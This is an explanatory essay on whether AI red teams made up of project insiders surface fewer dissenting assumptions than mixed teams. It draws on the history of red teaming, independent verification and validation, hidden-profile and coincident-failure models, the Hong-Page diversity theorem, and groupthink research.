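# Group composition and dissent in AI red-teaming exercises

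## What a red team is and what the question asks

A red team is a group asked to attack a system or challenge a plan in order to find its faults before others do. Armies, intelligence agencies, computer security firms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use the term, but not always for the same activity. Sometimes the team acts as an attacker, breaking into a network or writing prompts to get a chatbot to give an answer its developer has forbidden. At other times it examines the reasoning behind a plan, especially what the planners took for granted. In both cases, the choice of members may affect which faults the team finds.

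The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, whose officers used red pieces for the enemy, and to Cold War simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. After the invasion of Iraq, the US Army opened a school to teach planners to question their own assumptions, but it closed in 2021 without a replacement. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) argues that the habit of challenging plans has declined since, while cyber units have kept the name.

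### Attacking a system and challenging a plan

Defence bodies define "red team" differently. The Defense Science Board (2003), in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, advised the US Department of Defense to count both surrogate enemies and devil's advocates as red teams, because an organisation sets up both to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence (2021), in its *Red Teaming Handbook*, uses "red team" only for a group that challenges plans and ideas, and calls a group that takes on an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell". Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, explains why an organisation needs both. A war game tests a plan against the enemy's moves and exposes flaws in its execution, but a plan can do well in the game and still rest on a false belief, for example about what an allied army can do.

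In an invented example, a company is about to launch a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing law. The launch team assumes that users will write in English, so its engineers have written the safety tests in English and its managers hired English-speaking support staff. A red team that attacks the system will type in hostile requests, and may think to translate some into Portuguese to see whether the safety filter still works. A red team that challenges the plan will ask why anyone expects tenants to write in English at all. The launch team's assumption is common. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is still confined to English.

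AI red teams mostly attack systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teaming. All of them described a team exploiting an AI component, and none reported a pre-engagement stage, in which Sinha and colleagues would have a team work out which assets matter and how likely an attack on them is. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since a developer may question its plans in meetings that nobody labels red teaming or writes up. Still, criticism of the focus on attack is common. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, whereas a red team could ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI.

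Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found the description of red teaming in a US presidential executive order "strikingly vague". Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, summarised a workshop on AI policy whose participants thought the method useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown ones. An assumption that nobody on a project has examined is almost by definition an unknown risk, so a study of red teams that counts only successful attacks will miss much of why the choice of members matters.

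### Who sits on the team

Four kinds of red team composition are relevant here. A same-project team consists entirely of people who work on the project under review, here the chatbot's engineers and managers. A separate team in the same organisation might come from the company's security department. Outside reviewers are people or bodies that the developer does not employ. A mixed team combines project members with people from another department or organisation.

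The makeup of red teams varies even more in AI. *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024) reports one workshop speaker's finding that teams ranged from subject experts to random samples of community members to language models that did the red teaming themselves.

Some definitions specify who can do the red teaming. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define AI red teaming as a "third-party" evaluation, which would exclude the launch team's own review. Earlier editions of the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook dealt with independent red teams, but the 2021 edition promotes a "red team mindset", in which planners apply the techniques to their own work from day to day. The ministry says it made the change because time and staff are short. It still rates an external team as very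 effective because such a team has no stake in the plan, but warns that the original planners may resent outsiders or dismiss them as inexpert.

The "diversity" that outsiders bring can mean at least three things. Demographic diversity concerns traits such as age, sex, ethnicity or first language. Professional diversity concerns training and occupation, and organisational diversity concerns whom people work for and on what. A Portuguese-speaking engineer on the launch team adds demographic variety but no organisational variety. An auditor from another firm who speaks only English does the reverse, and may be less likely than the engineer to think of tenants who write in Portuguese. The Defense Science Board combined several of these kinds when it advised choosing members for their expertise, their professional or cultural perspective, their imagination or their taste for criticism, from inside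 the organisation or outside it. A finding about one kind of diversity cannot be applied to another without further evidence, and the difference between a same-project team and a mixed team is organisational.

### What counts as a dissenting assumption

A dissenting assumption is a reviewer's premise that conflicts with one the project relies on. In the example, the project assumes that users will write in English, and a reviewer answers that many tenants will write in the language they speak at home. If the reviewer is right, the launch team has tested the wrong thing and hired the wrong support staff.

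That is different from a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the system itself, such as a filter that blocks a request in English but allows it in Portuguese. The two are often related, since someone who finds the weak filter has good reason to ask about the tenants. But either can occur alone. For example, the filter might work perfectly in Portuguese while the support staff cannot read users' Portuguese messages.

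Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification and validation. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware. Verification means checking whether the builders met the requirements, while validation means checking whether the product solves the right problem, including, for example, whether it uses "the proper system assumptions". If the chatbot's requirements mention only English, the launch team can pass every verification check and still fail tenants who need another language.

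A complaint is different from a dissenting assumption. "The launch date is too early" expresses displeasure but doesn't contradict a stated premise. A colleague could turn it into a dissenting assumption by asking what people assumed when they set the date, perhaps that two weeks are enough to test the filter in other languages.

The definition does not require the dissenter to be right. A trial might show that nearly all tenants do write in English, which would mean the launch team was correct and lost an afternoon to the reviewer's objection. A team that raises more dissenting assumptions has therefore challenged the project more, but has not necessarily reviewed it better.

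### From a private doubt to a written finding

A dissenting assumption surfaces only if someone on the red team holds it, notices that it matters to the project and tells the others, and the team then records it in its report. Who is on the team can affect each of these steps.

Whether anyone holds the view depends on who is on the team. Someone who has worked on a housing charity's telephone line may know that many callers struggle in English, while an engineer who has seen only the test data may not. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight that combines experts on the topic with good analysts who know nothing about it. This is practitioners' advice, from a manual that is explicitly not a comprehensive academic treatment of its subject.

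People may also fail to notice an assumption they know enough to question. The Portuguese-speaking engineer may write to her landlord in Portuguese and never connect this with the English-only test set. Projects seldom write down the premises that seem most obvious, so the ministry's handbook has reviewers look for implicit assumptions as well as explicit ones, using words such as "typically" and "experience has shown" as clues. They then rate each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. A newcomer may find the focus on English odd at first sight, but may also not know that the safety tests are all in English, because nobody thought to mention it.

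The member then has to speak up. The *Red Team Handbook*, from the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, opens with a planning meeting of people with similar training and shared experience whose plan fails. One possible reason is that the most junior person knew of a problem but was afraid to contradict a superior. The Defense Science Board describes an engineer on a red team who finds it hard to challenge the chief engineer, for whom he has worked and will work again. The first example is a teaching story and the second is a generalisation from experience, so neither shows how often people keep quiet. Both illustrate a pressure that is stronger for project members than for outsiders. Outsiders face other pressures, and the board's list of causes of failure includes a red team trying to guess what its sponsor wants to hear.

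Recording dissent is the easiest part to overlook. Gerber recalls that in 2013 her team disputed two assumptions in the command's plans: that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that the Assad government in Syria would soon collapse. The planners acknowledged the alternatives, but they had no procedure for writing them into formal plans without an order, and no duty to show them to decision-makers. This is one participant's recollection, and it concerns the planners' documents more than the red team's own, but a team leader who tidies up a draft can lose a dissenting view in much the same way.

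A short list of challenges in a final report is therefore ambiguous. The launch team's reviewers may all have believed that tenants write in English, or three of them may have doubted it and said nothing. Recruiting a member with different experience would help if they all believed it, but might achieve very little if some had kept their doubts to themselves, unless the new member also found it easier to speak.

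### Three kinds of independence

People can be outsiders to different degrees, and software engineering has settled terms for this. IEEE 1012, whose current edition is IEEE (2025), belongs to a tradition of independent verification and validation, in which people other than the builders check the work. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press), by a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, sets out three kinds of independence.

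- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem, with their own tools where that is practical.
- Managerial independence means that they answer to an organisation outside the one that develops the system, and decide for themselves what to examine, by what methods, on what schedule and which issues to pursue.
- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development controls their budget, so that nobody on the project can divert the money or use it as pressure.

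The reviewer who doubts the English assumption lacks technical independence if she helped write the safety tests. She lacks managerial independence if she reports to the head of the launch, and financial independence if her fee comes from the launch budget, even if she works for another company.

The committee described arrangements that correspond roughly to three of the four compositions. Its "classical" form was outside review with all three kinds of independence, as on the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. The committee thought a separate team in the same company was prone to errors of omission, because reviewers and developers share a corporate culture. Its "embedded" form was closest to the same-project team. These reviewers were not outsiders placed inside the company; they worked alongside the developers and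 reported to the same managers. The committee warned that they might unconsciously approve faulty group decisions. These were the judgements of experienced engineers, not counts of missed errors. The committee also saw a drawback to distance from the developers. The US Air Force had told it that the further removed reviewers were, the later their findings arrived.

This scheme has no category for a mixed team, because the team's members differ from one another. A visitor from the housing charity might bring technical independence to the chatbot's review while the team as a whole still reported to the head of the launch and was funded from the launch budget.

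### The question

The question compares two red teams of equal size that examine the same AI project with the same documents, instructions and number of hours. One team consists entirely of people who work on the project, while the other includes some people from outside it. The question is whether the same-project team surfaces fewer dissenting assumptions than the mixed team, and how one could measure any difference. The teams must be the same size because adding an outsider to one of them would also give it an extra reviewer.

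No published experiment appears to have made this comparison on an AI system. The available evidence is indirect and includes theories of how groups share and withhold information, research on groupthink (when a group's desire for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives), and laboratory experiments on uniform and mixed groups. It also includes tests of written procedures for challenging assumptions, and records of what auditors and software inspectors caught and missed. The most closely related evidence comes from studies of who tests AI models and from developers' accounts of their own red teams. Experimenters can assign people to teams at random, but they usually have to give them a puzzle instead of a product they have spent a year building. Developers' accounts concern real products, but seldom include a second team for comparison.

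## Why membership could matter: the theoretical case for and against mixed teams

An outsider may know facts that project members lack, or see assumptions that members no longer notice. Psychologists have studied how groups handle facts that only one member knows, and software engineers have modeled mathematically what happens when several people share a blind spot. Neither line of research was about red teams, and both also suggest ways a mixed team could waste its advantage.

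### Facts that only one member knows

A hidden profile is a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that are each known to only one member. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) described this kind of task before it had that name. In the paper's illustration, three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

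| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 |

Each of the three members knows three facts favoring A and four favoring B, so they all arrive preferring B, although their combined facts favor A. For the tenants' chatbot, B might mean launching in English on the planned date, and A might mean testing other languages first. Everyone on the team knows the reasons to launch because the project's managers repeat them every week, but the reasons to wait are split among the members. One has seen Portuguese messages in the trial logs, and another knows that the support staff speak only English.

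If the three exchanged everything they knew, they would switch to A. Stasser and Titus argued that they often won't, partly because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each member has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that only one member knows has a 0.3 chance of coming up, while one that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer. In Stasser and Titus's test, 83% of student groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when his merits were divided among them.

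A mixed team starts with a larger pool of facts, which matters because discussion can't bring out a fact that no member knows. But an outsider's facts are often known only to her, and such facts are the most likely to go unmentioned. Stasser and Titus saw this problem in the common practice of adding experts or representatives of special groups to a committee. These members can help a committee most when everyone else's information supports the wrong conclusion, but that is also when discussion is least likely to correct the error.

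The theory applies to unstructured, face-to-face discussion in which a group has to agree on one option. A red team instead produces a list, which can include an objection that only one member supports. Someone still has to mention a fact before the team can record it, but the pull towards the majority's preference should be weaker unless the team leader insists on a report that everyone will sign.

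### Blind spots that colleagues share

People who have the same facts may still overlook the same things. The mathematics of this comes from attempts to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the programs' answers to a vote. The engineers hoped that the programs would fail on different occasions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed that this was too optimistic even if the teams never spoke to each other.

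Their argument rests on the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If one picks two programs at random and runs both on x, they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average difficulty of an input and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies. Engineers who assumed that failures were independent were counting only the first term. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than those engineers expected.

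The more unevenly difficulty varies, the more often failures coincide compared with what independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee describe two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails with probability 0.26, barely above the 0.25 expected under independence. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) invented a case in which nearly all inputs are trivial and most programs fail on the rest. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time and a random pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence would predict. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs also found that failures coincided more often than expected by chance.

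Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to the search for faults in a single program. Here θ is the probability that a method of checking misses a particular fault. Using one method twice finds fewer faults than two independent checks would, because a fault missed the first time is probably one that the method is bad at finding. The model can describe a red team if each reviewer is treated as a method of checking. This is an analogy, though the paper opens with a similar case, in which someone asks a colleague to check his arithmetic.

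Suppose the chatbot project relies on many questionable assumptions, half about the software and half about tenants. An insider misses each software assumption with probability 0.2 and each tenant assumption with probability 0.8, so on average she misses an assumption with probability 0.5. If three insiders' misses were independent across the whole set, all three would miss an average assumption with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. But if their misses are independent only within each half, all three miss a software assumption with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 and a tenant assumption with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The average is 0.26, more than twice as high. A fourth insider would lower it only to about 0.21.

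Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that work by different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. For methods A and B, the probability that both fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same things. It is negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

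If one of the three insiders is replaced with an outsider whose easy and hard assumptions are the reverse of theirs, the team misses an assumption about software with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 and one about tenants with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, an average of 0.08. The improvement comes entirely from the mixture, since the outsider and the colleague she replaced each miss half of all assumptions. Three outsiders like her would miss an average of 0.26, the same as three insiders.

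Such a neat reversal is unlikely in practice. Littlewood and colleagues, in their 2001 review, thought that nobody could at the time justify assuming a negative covariance in a real software project, and that two methods would probably both do poorly on many of the same things. A partial difference would still help. An outsider who missed each assumption with probability 0.5 would bring the team's average probability of a miss to (0.02 + 0.32)/2 = 0.17. An outsider with the same strengths and weaknesses as the insiders, perhaps an engineer who builds English-language chatbots for another firm, would leave it at 0.26.

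These figures also assume that an objection reaches the report if one member notices the problem. Some team leaders may want a second member to back it. Under that rule, three insiders fail to record an average assumption with probability (0.104 + 0.896)/2 = 0.5, and the mixed team fails with probability (0.296 + 0.704)/2, which is also 0.5. The outsider's advantage disappears because the insiders seldom notice the assumptions about tenants that she would need them to support. The 2001 review contains a similar warning that using different methods to write software does not always help when two of three programs must be right.

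### What outsiders do not know, and what people do not say

Outsiders may know too little about a project to notice its assumptions. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method that fails on different things can still be a bad choice if it fails much more often. In the example, if the outsider missed everything with probability 0.8, the mixed team's probability of a miss would be (0.032 + 0.512)/2 = 0.272, slightly worse than that of three insiders.

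An outsider's ignorance does less harm when it concerns things the insiders already see. An outsider who missed every assumption about the software would still improve the team, as long as she missed fewer than 75% of the assumptions about tenants. A visitor from the housing charity may therefore be worth having even if she never understands how the safety filter works, but someone has to tell her which tenants the project expects to serve.

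People may also speak less freely among strangers. Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety in 1999 as a belief shared by a team's members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question, without suffering for it. A newly assembled mixed team may lack this belief. The engineer may be reluctant to discuss the project's weaknesses in front of a visitor, and the visitor may not ask a question in case the answer is obvious. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that laboratory groups of acquaintances were better than groups of strangers at combining clues that members held separately, though groups of two acquaintances and one stranger also did well.

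Familiarity may make people either more candid or less candid. Colleagues who trust one another may feel safe disagreeing, or they may avoid it to protect the friendship. In Irving Janis's model, close-knit groups are the ones at risk of groupthink.

Silence can easily outweigh the benefit of a different perspective. Suppose each member of the mixed team voices only half of what they notice. An insider who notices an assumption about software with probability 0.8 now raises it with probability 0.4, so the probability of failing to raise it increases from 0.2 to 0.6. For assumptions about tenants, it increases from 0.8 to 0.9. For the outsider, the figures for software and tenants are swapped. The table gives the probability that nobody raises an assumption.

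| Team | About software | About tenants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three insiders who say everything | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.26 |
| Two insiders and an outsider who say everything | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.08 |
| The same mixed team, but the outsider voices half | 0.036 | 0.384 | 0.21 |
| The same mixed team, but everyone voices half | 0.324 | 0.486 | 0.405 |
| Three insiders who voice half | 0.216 | 0.729 | 0.47 |

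A mixed team whose members voice only half of what they notice does much worse than three insiders who voice everything. To match those insiders, the mixed team's members would have to voice about 68% of what they notice. But if the insiders would also voice only half in a team of their own, the mixed team would still do better. The case against outsiders therefore holds only if people speak up less in mixed teams than among colleagues, and project members have their own reasons to stay quiet, such as having to work for the chief engineer again.

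People often avoid the same subjects, but the table treats each silence as independent. If the head of the launch is proud of the English-only design, every insider may hesitate to question it. Their silences would then overlap, as blind spots do, and an outsider who did not report to her would be more useful than these figures imply.

### Whether variety can make up for ability

A manager may reply that the most capable reviewers all work on the project already. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that seems to answer this, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their "problem solvers" are procedures that start from one possible answer and move to another that is at least as good. The solvers work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped. The theorem has four main conditions:

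- Applying the same solver again to its own result changes nothing.
- Every solver sometimes stops short of the best answer.
- For every answer except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers from a large random sample, because the best performers get stuck in the same places. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the advantage of varied groups to superadditivity, meaning that people's tools can achieve more together than separately. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, which announced the result, explained that "diversity" here meant differences in how solvers represent and attack a problem, not necessarily differences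 in race, sex, age or experience. Having different employers doesn't make solvers diverse in this sense either.

Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. She gave a counterexample showing that it also needs the condition that no two answers are equally good. To illustrate the corrected version, she imagined picking solvers by throwing a die, with a different solver for each face. A team picked by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. The fifty best picks from ten thousand throws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, so that team gets stuck wherever that solver does. Nobody recruiting a team can choose among thousands of copies of six applicants, and the theorem gives no guarantee about a small group of different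 people.

Hong and Page had also run a simulation with small groups. Each solver had an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, and used them to search 2,000 positions for the highest value. A group of ten random solvers beat a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed that diversity explained it. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the places in which two solvers' lists differed. Thompson found that groups with the highest possible score on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

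A defender of Hong and Page can reply that the score is a poor measure of variety. It treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. In the sample groups that Thompson printed, the ten best solvers use 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, and three of those solvers have the same steps in different orders. The ten random solvers use 19. Variety of steps could therefore explain why the random group won, although one pair of groups is not enough to show that it does. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated and analysed the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

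For red teams, the theorem adds little to the blind-spot model. In the theorem, solvers all agree on which of two answers is better and pass on their results without loss, but real reviewers argue about whether an assumption matters and sometimes keep quiet. The theorem still offers a useful idea, that a less able reviewer who gets stuck in different places from the rest of the team can be worth more than another reviewer like them.

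### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations predict different results if each reviewer writes a private list of doubtful assumptions before the team meets and someone later compares the lists with the discussion and the report.

| Explanation | Private lists | Discussion and report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | Insiders miss the same assumptions, and outsiders list some of them | The mixed team's advantage is already present when one pools the private lists |
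| Facts that one member knows | Outsiders list objections based on facts that insiders lack | Objections that only one person listed tend to drop out, even harmless ones |
| Outsiders' lack of project knowledge | Outsiders' lists are short, or project members can easily refute them | A better briefing improves the outsiders' contribution |
| Low psychological safety | Members list doubts that they later keep to themselves | Awkward objections drop out even if several people listed them, and anonymous submission brings them back |
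| Variety of approach, as in Hong and Page's theorem | Reviewers who work in different ways list different assumptions | The advantage depends on how members approach the problem, whoever employs them |

Several of these effects could operate at once. For example, an outsider might notice twice as many assumptions about tenants as any insider but mention only half of them. Comparing only the final reports would then show no benefit from including her.

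## Groupthink: the case histories and the later tests

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, gave the best-known explanation of why close colleagues fail to challenge a plan. He called the failure groupthink and developed the theory in the early 1970s from accounts of American foreign policy disasters. In *Groupthink*, an early outline of the theory, he argued that the danger is greatest when a close-knit group faces a crisis. If Janis was right, colleagues on an AI project may judge its assumptions poorly even when they know enough to question them.

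### Janis's model

Janis described a chain of causes. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, trace it from three kinds of starting condition:

- Cohesion, roughly how much members like one another and value belonging to the group. Janis thought that groupthink could not occur without it, but that it was not enough on its own.
- Structural faults. The group has little contact with outsiders (insulation), its leader pushes a preferred solution, it lacks a methodical way of reaching decisions, or its members share a social background and ideology (homogeneity).
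- A stressful situation. Members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or they have lost confidence because of recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

Homogeneity among members bears directly on who should sit on a red team, but it was missing from Janis's 1972 book on groupthink, according to *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research by Esser (1998). Janis inferred it from the Watergate cover-up and added it in the 1982 edition.

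These conditions lead members to seek agreement, and Janis listed eight symptoms of this. Members believe that the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They also censor their own doubts, take silence for consent, and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and other members. The group then decides badly, considering few alternatives, ignoring new evidence against its first choice, consulting experts too little, and making no contingency plans.

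Janis thought that members absorb the group's norms so thoroughly that they go easy on the plan even in their own thinking. He didn't see fear as the main reason they kept quiet, and he accepted that people who feel secure in a group worry less about being punished for disagreeing. If he was right, the chatbot's engineers would not notice the English-only assumption at all, and their private lists would contain no more doubts than their report.

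### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles, backed by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed at the Bay of Pigs in a failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy and his advisers had approved the plan. They believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that his army was too weak to stop a small brigade from holding a beachhead, and that he could not put down an uprising. All three beliefs were false. Janis blamed much of the error on faulty intelligence, but pointed out that no adviser had questioned the CIA's planners about these beliefs.

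Arthur Schlesinger, a historian among the advisers, objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum to President Kennedy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside at a party and told him not to press the point. Rusk heard strong objections from three officials outside the group and did not pass them on. The president let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it, and did not call on Schlesinger when he asked the others for their votes.

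Kennedy also invited an outsider, Senator William Fulbright, to tell the advisers about his misgivings in person, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Everyone heard Fulbright's dissent, unlike Schlesinger's, but the group didn't discuss it.

Janis's account of President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam describes a subtler way of containing dissent. According to James Thomson, a historian who had worked in the White House and the State Department, the group tolerated doubters as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the fundamental assumptions behind earlier decisions. A red team drawn from the project it is testing might, if it had similar habits, produce a long list of criticisms that hardly ever question the project's assumptions.

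Janis contrasted these cases with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and many of the same advisers chose a naval blockade over an immediate attack. This time Kennedy brought in outside experts for the members to question, divided the group into subgroups and stayed away from some meetings. Several of the remedies that Janis later recommended concern who takes part:

- Invite outside experts to meetings and encourage them to challenge members' views.
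- Have members discuss the group's thinking with trusted associates elsewhere and report the reactions.
- Split the group into subgroups that meet separately from time to time.
- Set up several independent groups to work on the same problem.

He also recommended appointing a devil's advocate, which changes what a member does but not who belongs to the group.

The contrast between the two crises is weak evidence about the effect of membership. The core of the group stayed much the same, and Kennedy changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the outside experts contributed. Even the missile crisis may have involved some groupthink. Clark McCauley, a psychologist who re-examined the cases in 1989, argued that the advisers had agreed very quickly on a tough military response and deliberated carefully only about its form.

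### Later studies of the historical record

Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the most ambitious study of historical cases in 1992. According to Esser, they examined Janis's seven cases and three more that he had suggested, using a Q sort, in which a rater ranks a set of statements by how well each describes the group. Raters based their rankings on books and articles about each decision, and the researchers compared these with the rankings expected for a perfect example of groupthink or of careful deliberation. The results agreed with Janis's classification of his seven cases. Of the three new cases, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted groupthink, but the American attempts to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran did not.

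Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the search for agreement, while cohesion and a stressful situation were weakly linked to it. However, the analysis combined the faults into a single factor, so it can't separate the effect of insulation from that of a directive leader. It also covered only ten decisions, and the historians who described them knew how they had turned out.

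McCauley examined the conditions separately across eight decisions, counting the missile crisis as two, and classed six as groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion did not separate the good decisions from the bad. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted a solution, and homogeneity. But the pattern is weak. Aldag and Fuller counted how often McCauley's six other conditions occurred, leaving out cohesion and external threat because all eight cases shared them. The six conditions were present 21 out of 36 possible times in the groupthink decisions (58%) and 5 out of 12 in the others (42%). Without Watergate, where all six were present, the groupthink figure falls to 15 out of 30 (50%).

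McCauley also asked whether members had been persuaded. He thought they had in four of the six groupthink decisions, but in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions some had agreed in public while disagreeing in private. Based on very few cases, he suggested that members may be more likely to agree only in public when they are less alike. A mixed team could therefore have more doubts than a uniform one without voicing more of them.

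Insulation and homogeneity do not always lead to groupthink. Neck and Moorhead studied the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean, and found that it was insulated, homogeneous, cohesive and under stress, but showed no symptoms of groupthink. They credited this mainly to the jury's methodical procedure. The jury also had no leader pushing for a verdict.

### Cohesion in the laboratory

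Experiments provide little evidence that cohesion causes bad decisions. Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the results of laboratory tests (nine, by Esser's count) and found that cohesion had no significant overall effect on decision quality. Cohesion may do harm in large groups when it comes from members liking one another, but it seems less harmful when it comes from commitment to the task or pride in the group. A project team's cohesion probably comes from all three.

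Some of the experiments also measured self-censorship, which is a more direct guide to dissent than decision quality. In a 1985 experiment, Carrie Leana gave each student facts that the others lacked, so that she could count what they held back. Groups whose members had worked together on class projects held back less than groups whose members had not. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) and Turner and colleagues (1992) also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, whereas Janis had predicted more.

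The findings on open disagreement are less clear. Courtright (1978) told some groups of students that they were compatible and others that they would probably dislike one another. The compatible groups disagreed less only when he had also told them that time was short and cooperation essential. Reviewers report opposite results for Moorhead and Montanari's teams. Esser reports that cohesive teams discouraged dissent more, while Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion increased dissent.

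Defenders of Janis can object that the experimenters never created real cohesion, since students who have met a few times are not much like engineers who have spent a year building a chatbot. Turner and colleagues tried to make members see themselves as a group by giving them labels and having them discuss what they had in common. They also told some groups that a video of their discussion would be used in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. Cohesion may therefore matter more when a team fears public failure, as a launch team might.

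### Directive leaders and insulation

The evidence about leaders is more consistent. Flowers (1977) trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution, then gave the groups a problem about a teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, whether or not the members already knew one another. Richardson (1994) found more self-censorship under directive leaders, and Leana found that groups with such leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's. Yet Leana's students privately agreed less with a directive leader's solution, so some apparently had doubts they did not press. In Moorhead and Montanari's study, teams whose leaders promoted a solution discouraged dissent but considered more alternatives.

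Aldag and Fuller accept that directive leadership has the most consistent support of Janis's conditions, but think this is partly true by definition. A group whose leader prevents open discussion of alternatives will discuss few of them. This criticism applies less to Leana's finding about private disagreement, which does not follow from the definition.

Only one laboratory study has tested insulation, the condition that an outsider most obviously changes. Moorhead and Montanari used a questionnaire to measure it in teams of business students competing in a management simulation. The more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. Since the researchers did not assign teams to be insulated, some other difference between the teams may explain these results. None of the eleven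 laboratory studies in Esser's review added an outside expert to some groups and not to others, so they did not test Janis's main remedy concerning membership.

### Hindsight and other criticisms

Janis studied decisions that had failed and looked for what the groups had in common. Aldag and Fuller object that this method cannot show what causes failure, because successful groups may have the same features. They also cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad. Knowing that the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, for example, affects how a historian interprets Schlesinger's silence. Tetlock and colleagues found no groupthink behind the failed hostage rescue in Iran, which suggests that decisions can also fail without it.

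In 1987 Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises for signs of poor decision-making, such as a weak search for information. Crises with more of these signs ended worse for the United States. This supports the part of groupthink theory that says poor procedure leads to poor results, but it is not evidence that cohesion or insulation caused the poor procedure.

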